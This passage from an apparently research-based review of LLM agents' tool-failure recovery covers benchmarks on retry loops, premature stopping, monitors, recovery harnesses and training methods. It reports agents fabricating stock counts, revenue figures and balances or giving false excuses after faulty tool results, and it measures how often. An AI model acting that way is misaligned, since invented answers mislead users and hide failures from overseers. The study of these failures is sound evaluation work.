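| GPT-4o | 42.3 | 46.3 | 6.3 | 0.3 | 4.7 |

The better models chose the substitute about three quarters of the time. That is much higher than the 38.1% average recovery from explicit permanent faults in ToolMaze, where the agent may have to find a longer route or recognise that none exists. GPT-4o usually switched tools too, but more often to one that did something else.

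Sun and colleagues treat using the substitute as the best response in every case. That is right for a permanent fault, but retrying once can take less work than switching when the fault might be temporary. Some of Gemini 2.5 Flash's retries may therefore have been reasonable.

### Retrying too long and stopping too soon

An agent that keeps retrying a permanent fault is in a retry loop. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested for this with real files, databases and a local web server. When a call failed visibly and the fault was permanent, most agents repeated it at most once. In the 129 runs with three or more retries, agents answered correctly only 10.9% of the time and usually ended by reporting the failure or giving no answer.

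Those runs had a lower rate of false answers (7.0%) than runs with at most one retry (20.7%). But the second group includes silent faults, which give the agent no visible failure to retry, so the difference doesn't show that retrying makes agents more honest. When Kaynar and colleagues looked only at refused permissions and missing logins, the rate of false answers was 11% to 15% regardless of the number of retries.

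A simple limit on identical calls can end a retry loop, but an agent can also waste its time by making different calls. In PlanBench-XL, each model had its own typical way of failing:

| Model | Most common ending of a failed run | Share, no blocking | Share, with blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Says that it cannot find the answer | 77.3% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Keeps searching without reaching an answer | 90.8% | 85.1% |
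| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Gives a wrong value | 58.8% | 65.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Gives a wrong value | 81.7% | 71.7% |

GPT-5.4 does the least harm when it fails, because it reports honestly and a person can take over. But every task had a solution, and the agent was told this in the prompt. Stopping as readily would have been correct in ToolMaze's single-route tasks. A developer therefore cannot fix the problem just by making an agent more or less willing to give up, because the agent has to work out whether a route remains.

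Models differ greatly in how well they recognise that no available tool can do the task. Sun and colleagues removed a necessary tool from some tasks and measured how often models declined to produce a plan. GPT-5 declined in 75% of cases, Gemini 3 Pro in 65% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 16%. Wang and colleagues found a similar split when they gave agents only irrelevant functions. Llama 3.3 was much more likely to give up early than Qwen 2.5, which generally persisted.

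### Invented values

The most harmful response to a failure is to make up the missing result. At the shop, after check_stock fails, the agent might tell the customer that three lamps are in stock. In a study published in November 2026, Kaynar and colleagues measured such answers in 2,100 runs with planted faults. Each of their 30 tasks has a known answer and an alternative way to reach it. A transient fault clears on half of the retries.

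DeepSeek-V4 answered correctly in 67.6% of runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 62.9%, compared with 33.0% for Llama 3.1 70B and 18.9% for Llama 3.1 8B. DeepSeek and Haiku had similar accuracy, but Haiku stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact in 19.0% of runs, more than three times DeepSeek's 5.5%.

The type of fault also made a large difference, as the averages over the four models show:

| Fault | Correct | Wrong or unsupported value | Failure reported or no answer |
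|---|---|---|---|
| Result with part of the data missing or altered | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed result | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission to read a file refused | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

Kaynar and colleagues call all the wrong values "fabrication", but the agent calculated some of them correctly from incomplete data. In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table. The agent added up those rows and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. A check of its arithmetic against the tool's response would have passed.

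The 38.3% probably understates the danger of partial data, because the fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred, for example when the tool had returned only one row. By contrast, when agents were refused permission, they seldom gave false answers, but they also seldom found the alternative built into each task.

The team then changed only what the faulty tool returned. When it returned an empty result instead of misleading partial data, correct answers rose from 42.0% to 55.6%. This suggests that a wrapper that withholds bad data could help, though the agents still failed to answer correctly in 44.4% of runs.

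In the test by Sethi and colleagues described earlier, each of the 1,024 items asks for one exact value, such as a bank balance, and the tool never returns it, however often the agent retries. Gemini 2.5 Flash was always honest when the tool reported an error. When the tool reported success, the rate of dishonest answers depended on what appeared in place of the value:

| Tool result marked as successful | Dishonest answers |
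|---|---|
| Value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | 45.3% |
| Corrupted value, such as "#Zx!!" | 23.3% |
| Outdated or expired value | 18.6% |
| Required field missing | 14.0% |
| Empty result | 8.1% |
| Response cut off before the value | 3.5% |

The model gave dishonest responses most often when something else appeared where the answer should have been. These responses include repeated placeholders and false excuses as well as made-up numbers.

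The low rate for cut-off responses seems to conflict with the high rate for partial data in the other study. The rates probably differ because some missing data is easier to notice. A response that breaks off before the balance is obviously incomplete, but half a sales table can look complete.

Even explicit errors led to some false answers in Kaynar and colleagues' experiments, but to none in this one. Their tasks had several steps, so an agent that lost one source usually had other data to build an answer from. In this experiment, an agent asked for a single bank balance had no other data to use.

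The prompt also affects how often a model answers dishonestly. In their main prompt, Sethi and colleagues told the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned, and 14.1% of answers were dishonest. Without that instruction, 10.2% were. With the standard prompt from CrewAI, a framework for building agents, the rate was 24.7%, though that test used a slightly different procedure. The team also read the standard prompts of nine agent frameworks and found no instructions in any of them for handling a tool error or an unusable result.

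## What helps agents replan

After a wrapper rejects check_stock's count of −3, the agent needs to know which other tools could return a stock count, which remaining steps need one, and which attempts have already failed. Developers can supply some of this information through the wrapper's messages or the harness's recovery logic, or they can train the model to recover.

### Warnings that name other tools

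*Outcome Monitors*, the source of SilentGuard's learned rules, relies on rules that Panthi and Abdelfattah call contracts. Their software learns contracts by reading tool responses from runs without a fault. It keeps a rule only if the rule held in every example and there were enough examples:

| Kind of rule | Minimum evidence | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| The response repeats a value from the call | 2 calls | get_order returns the order number in the request |
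| A number is always above zero | 3 responses | The price of an item |
| A field has one of a few values | 4 responses, at most 8 values | The status of an order |
| Two numbers have a fixed linear relation | 4 responses, at least 3 different values | The total is the price plus €5 for delivery |
| One date never comes before another | 2 responses | Delivery comes after the order |

The software also learns which fields a response must contain and what type each field must be. For ToolMaze, it learned 15,041 contracts from 400 fault-free runs in under two seconds, without calling a model. The team checked each task only with contracts from other tasks.

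When a response breaks a contract, the monitor leaves the response in place and adds a short warning. In one case, a weather tool returned text where the temperature should have been a whole number. The warning named the tool and the field, and gave the expected and observed types. It then listed two tools the agent could try, the same weather tool again and one from another weather service.

The monitor takes these alternatives from ToolMaze's public data on which tools can replace each other, and lists only those available for the task. The agent can ignore the list. In the main experiment, 91.5% of the warnings listed at least two alternatives, so the agent usually still had to choose.

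That experiment tested four models (DeepSeek V4 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen 3.7 Plus and Qwen 3.7 Max) on 80 of ToolMaze's harder tasks, each with a silent fault. The warnings raised the number of completed runs from 35 of 320 (10.9%) to 90 (28.1%). Every model improved, by 12.5 to 25 percentage points, and the two DeepSeek models still improved when they could reason at length before acting. After a warning, agents called a listed replacement 48.6% of the time, some other tool 33.5% of the time, and the same tool again 14.0% of the time.

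More than 70% of the runs still failed. Seven runs failed with the warnings even though the same model had completed the same task without them.

Panthi and Abdelfattah then planted two faults in the order lookup of τ-bench's retail tasks. The warning raised completion from 41 to 55 of 100 runs for DeepSeek V4 Flash, and by 12 points for V4 Pro. All of Flash's net gain came from orders with an impossible status, where completed runs rose from 6 to 20 of 50. When the payment didn't match the price of the items, Flash completed 35 of 50 runs with or without the warning, because most of these tasks did not depend on the wrong amount.

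### Which part of the warning helps

To find out what helped, the team ran 57 new ToolMaze tasks with each DeepSeek model under three conditions. In two of the conditions, every tool result came with the same general caution, "This result may be unreliable; verify it before relying on it." Only one of those two also included the list of tools.

| Condition | V4 Flash, completed of 57 | V4 Pro, completed of 57 | Both |
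|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 17 | 12 | 25.4% |
| Warning without the list | 14 | 16 | 26.3% |
| Warning with the list | 19 | 24 | 37.7% |

The gain disappeared when the list was removed. The agent already had access to the listed tools, but none of ToolMaze's 270 tool descriptions named a tool's replacements. Without the list, the agent had to work out which tools could replace others.

Adding details about the fault to the warning made no detectable difference. In another comparison, both warnings included the list, but one also named the faulty field while the other gave only the general caution. Agents completed 40 of 114 runs with the details and 43 without them. Moving the warning from the faulty result to a later, normal-looking one also made little difference, with 32 completed runs instead of 33. These experiments could reliably detect only differences of about 18 points, so details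 and timing may still have a moderate effect.

The list cannot explain the gains on τ-bench, because the warning there only referred the agent to "the available documented tools". But the warning did include the expected and observed values, which may matter more in a shop with few tools than in ToolMaze, where the main difficulty is finding a substitute tool.

In a separate comparison on 80 tasks, agents completed 53 of 160 runs with warnings of this kind and 29 without them, and the warnings added 7% to the cost. Having a second model review every proposed call raised the number of completed runs only to 35 and multiplied the cost by six.

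Messages to the planner can create a security risk if they include text from an untrusted source. *Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) therefore limits failure reports to fixed templates, which slightly reduces the number of tasks completed.

### Faults that break no contract

On the faults built into ToolMaze, the contracts caught 79.6% of the bad results on difficult tasks and wrongly flagged 1.39% of the good ones. Those faults may be unusually easy for the contracts to catch, so the team ran a harder test using faults based on published incidents and designed by someone who had not seen the contracts. Detection fell to about 46%.

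In the runs with V4 Flash, the contracts caught 25 of 30 faults in structured values, but only 6 of 27 faults hidden in plausible text and none of the 8 truncated responses. The warnings did not raise completion in this test, though agents already completed about two thirds of the runs without them. The false value reached a later call or the final answer in about a fifth of the runs where the team could trace it, and about two thirds of those runs still counted as complete.

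A contract also depends on which runs the software learned from. If the shop's lamps were in stock in every recorded run, the software would learn that the count is always above zero and would flag a correct count of 0. If the lamps were out of stock in one run, it would not learn that rule and would accept a count of −3. A developer can avoid both mistakes by writing the rule "at least zero" by hand.

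### Warnings when there is no alternative

In SilentGuard's comparison, by contrast, a plain warning left about 70% of answers wrong, little better than no guard. The main difference is whether the agent can do anything useful with the warning. ToolMaze often offers a replacement tool or a retry that works, while SilentGuard's benchmark usually offers neither.

On that benchmark, Dip and colleagues also tested a warning that named recovery tools. Wrong answers fell to 37.2%, but correct answers also fell, from 16.4% without a guard to 9.8%. More than half of the runs ended without a count, so the warning made agents more cautious without leading them to the right number. A warning therefore needs to name a working alternative if one exists, and otherwise tell the agent that it may stop.

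The same team tested its own version of the Outcome Monitors warnings on 180 ToolMaze tasks with seven open models. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed under silent faults.

| Help for the agent | Fault on the first call only | Fault on every call |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist for inspecting results | 26.8 | 19.5 |
| Contract warnings | 36.3 | 24.8 |
| Checklist and warnings | 39.9 | 25.6 |
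| Checklist and warnings, flagged calls repeated once | 47.6 | 24.4 |
| Checklist and warnings, every call sent twice | 60.4 | 27.0 |

When a fault was temporary, an automatic retry helped more than any message to the agent. But sending every call twice also repeated bookings, payments and messages 2.36 times per run, compared with 0.24 times when the harness repeated only flagged calls. Neither kind of retry helped much when the fault was lasting.

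### Recovery logic in the harness

A harness can choose the recovery step itself. Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, describe a harness that does this in a fixed cycle:

1. It records each call, its result, the time it took and any error.
2. It looks for signs of failure, such as a timeout, a missing field, two contradictory sources or the same call repeated without progress.
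3. It assigns the failure to a class. A timeout points to an unavailable tool, for example, and a rejected argument points to a faulty call.
4. It chooses a recovery action for that class, preferring a small repair to a new plan.
5. It verifies the result. If the check fails, the cycle starts again until the budget for attempts, time or cost runs out.

At the shop, the harness would wait and then retry a stock lookup that timed out, fix a badly formatted product number in a call, and look for a second source if two stock counts disagreed. If nothing worked within the budget, it would return a partial answer with a note on what is missing, or alert a person.

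The main experiment compared this cycle with simpler methods on 100 constructed tasks. Fault intensity is the chance of a fault at each eligible tool step. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Fault intensity | Fixed workflow | Retry only | New plan after each failure | Full cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 30% | 80.4 | 98.4 | 98.2 | 99.6 |
| 40 to 50% | 49.3 | 86.7 | 85.2 | 97.3 |

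Diagnosis helped most when the harness had few chances to recover. With one recovery attempt, the full cycle completed 94.0% of tasks, compared with 88.2% for replanning and 85.3% for retrying. With five attempts, all three methods completed more than 99%. Removing the diagnosis step lowered completion from 99.3% to 95.7%.

These scores are weak evidence of how the cycle would work with a real agent, because the experiment used simulated tools and no language model. The experiment also generated new faults on each attempt, so even a plain retry had a good chance of success, which it would not have against ToolMaze's permanent faults.

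The results on silent faults depend on an even stronger assumption, that the verifier can judge results by each task's own success criteria. When tools returned plausible but wrong values, the harness without its verifier never began a recovery and returned a wrong answer in 17.6% of runs. With the verifier, it returned no wrong answers. But a real shop has no success criteria to show whether a stock count of 0 is true.

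Babu and Agrawal also ran a small test in which a live model chose the tools and wrote the answers. All three recovery methods completed all 30 of their runs, so the test shows that the cycle can run with a live model but not that it works better than retrying.

### Training on recovery examples

Training can teach a model to recover from tool failures as it chooses its next step. In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) trained four models on about 50,000 examples of tool use, 80% of which contained a failure. For each example, they took a run from an existing collection, inserted an error such as a timeout or a damaged response, and cut the run off at that point. GPT-5 then wrote the rest, in which the agent retried, corrected the call, switched to another tool, or stopped and honestly reported the failure.

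PALADIN also has a catalogue of more than 55 failures with advice for each. When a call fails, PALADIN finds the most similar entry and follows its advice. For example, if a service reports too many requests, the agent should wait as long as the service specifies. If the service rejects the login, the agent should check the key and stop if it is invalid.

The table gives the percentage of failures each agent recovered from on the team's main benchmark. The catalogue-only agent, included for comparison, did not have PALADIN's training. Instead, a second model flagged errors, and the agent chose from a prepared set of recovery actions.

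| Base model | No help | Catalogue only | Training only | PALADIN (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.8 | 63.4 | 48.6 | 79.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.8 | 76.3 | 61.4 | 89.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 37.7 | 81.7 | 73.3 | 94.7 |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.9 | 89.9 | 81.2 | 96.1 |

Combining the training with prepared recovery actions worked best, but the prepared actions alone beat the training alone for every model. A developer who cannot train a model could therefore get much of the benefit by putting a catalogue of recovery actions in the harness.

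The high scores should be read with some caution because GPT-5 wrote the recovery examples, simulated the tools and graded the runs against guidelines on how an agent should recover. An agent trained on GPT-5's recoveries may therefore have an advantage with this grader.

Evidence that PALADIN works with unfamiliar tools is also weaker than it first appears. Vuddanti and colleagues state that it keeps 95.2% of its recovery performance on tools it has not seen, but the recovery rates they quote for their test of new errors are the same as those on the main benchmark, so those rates do not separately support the 95.2% figure.

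### Training on the model's own errors

Prepared examples can become outdated during training, because the model makes different mistakes as it improves. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead generates recovery exercises from the model's latest errors. The method extends GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model makes several attempts at a task and learns to favour those that score above the group's average. If all the attempts fail equally, none scores above the average, so there is nothing to favour. Even when some succeed, a low score does not teach the model how to correct a bad call.

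Fission-GRPO adds these steps:

1. The model makes eight attempts at the next tool call in a conversation, and software scores them against a correct call.
2. For a badly formed call, the software supplies a fixed error message. For a well-formed but wrong call, a second model writes a realistic message that describes the problem without revealing the answer.
3. The software adds the failed call and the message to the conversation, and the model makes several new attempts from there.
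4. Training favours the attempts that correct the error.

The base models were Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B. On the multi-turn tasks of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark for tool use, Qwen3-8B's error recovery rate was 5.7 points higher than with GRPO alone. The next table gives its overall success rates. Training did not include the tools in τ-bench or τ²-bench.

| Tasks | Untrained | GRPO | Fission-GRPO |
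|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley, multi-turn | 28.75% | 42.75% | 46.75% |
| τ-bench, retail | 35.7% | 39.1% | 51.3% |
| τ-bench, airline | 23.2% | 36.0% | 40.0% |
| τ²-bench, retail | 29.8% | 28.1% | 36.8% |
| τ²-bench, airline | 28.0% | 26.0% | 32.0% |
| τ²-bench, telecom | 40.0% | 52.5% | 55.0% |

The gains carried over to unseen tools, which is better evidence of transfer than PALADIN provides. But these scores cover whole tasks, so they do not measure recovery separately. Another variant of GRPO also did slightly better on the retail and airline tasks of τ²-bench.

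On the Berkeley tasks, Fission-GRPO beat GRPO by 5.0 points in one setting and 2.4 in another when both had the same number of training updates, so extra training alone does not explain its gain.

Specific error messages helped in Fission-GRPO. Qwen3-8B reached 44.00% on the Berkeley tasks when every failed call produced the same general message during training, and 46.75% when the message described the actual mistake. The model had made a bad call, and a specific message showed it what to change. LeanGuard's refusals that name the broken rule help for the same reason. Outcome Monitors found no such benefit from details, probably because it deals with tools that return bad data for good calls. In that case, a description of the bad field does not show the agent where to find a good one.

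Both training methods start from a detected error, so they could help the shop's agent respond after a wrapper rejects −3, but they would not help it notice that a plausible count of 0 is wrong.

### What a response filter would have to know

A response filter can judge a stock count with a rule about stock counts. The approaches above draw on three further kinds of knowledge:

| Approach | Alternatives | The rest of the plan | What the agent has tried |
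|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome Monitors | A prepared list of replacements | Left to the agent | Not recorded by the monitor |
| Self-healing harness | Tools registered as equivalent | Stored by the harness | Stored, with a limit on attempts |
| PALADIN | General advice from a catalogue | Read from the conversation | Read from the conversation |
| Fission-GRPO | Inferred from the tool descriptions | Read from the conversation | The failed call and its error message |

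Knowledge of alternatives is the easiest to add. A developer can write a table of replacements once, and the Outcome Monitors experiment suggests that this can help even when the warning contains no details about the fault. But someone has to keep the table correct. For example, a second stock tool can't usefully replace the first if both read from the same faulty database.

A monitor needs state to record earlier attempts. The Outcome Monitors warning always lists the tool that has just failed, since a retry may work. If the fault is permanent, the agent gets the same suggestion after every failure. A harness that counts failures could remove check_stock from the list after its second failure.

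The plan is the hardest thing to supply from outside the agent. A table of substitutes is enough when one call can replace another, but when the replacement is a series of calls, replanning requires working out which results the agent already has and which later steps need the missing one. The self-healing harness stores a plan for this, but its main experiment used tasks with a plan written in advance. In an ordinary agent loop, the plan may exist only in the model's reasoning and can change after every result.

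For the shop, a useful message might therefore read: "check_stock has returned an invalid count twice. Try list_warehouse. If that also fails, tell the customer that stock cannot be checked." The harness can fill in the first two sentences from a counter and a table, while the agent works out how the new tool fits the remaining steps. If issue_refund times out, the message should not suggest another way to refund the customer until the shop knows whether the first refund went through.
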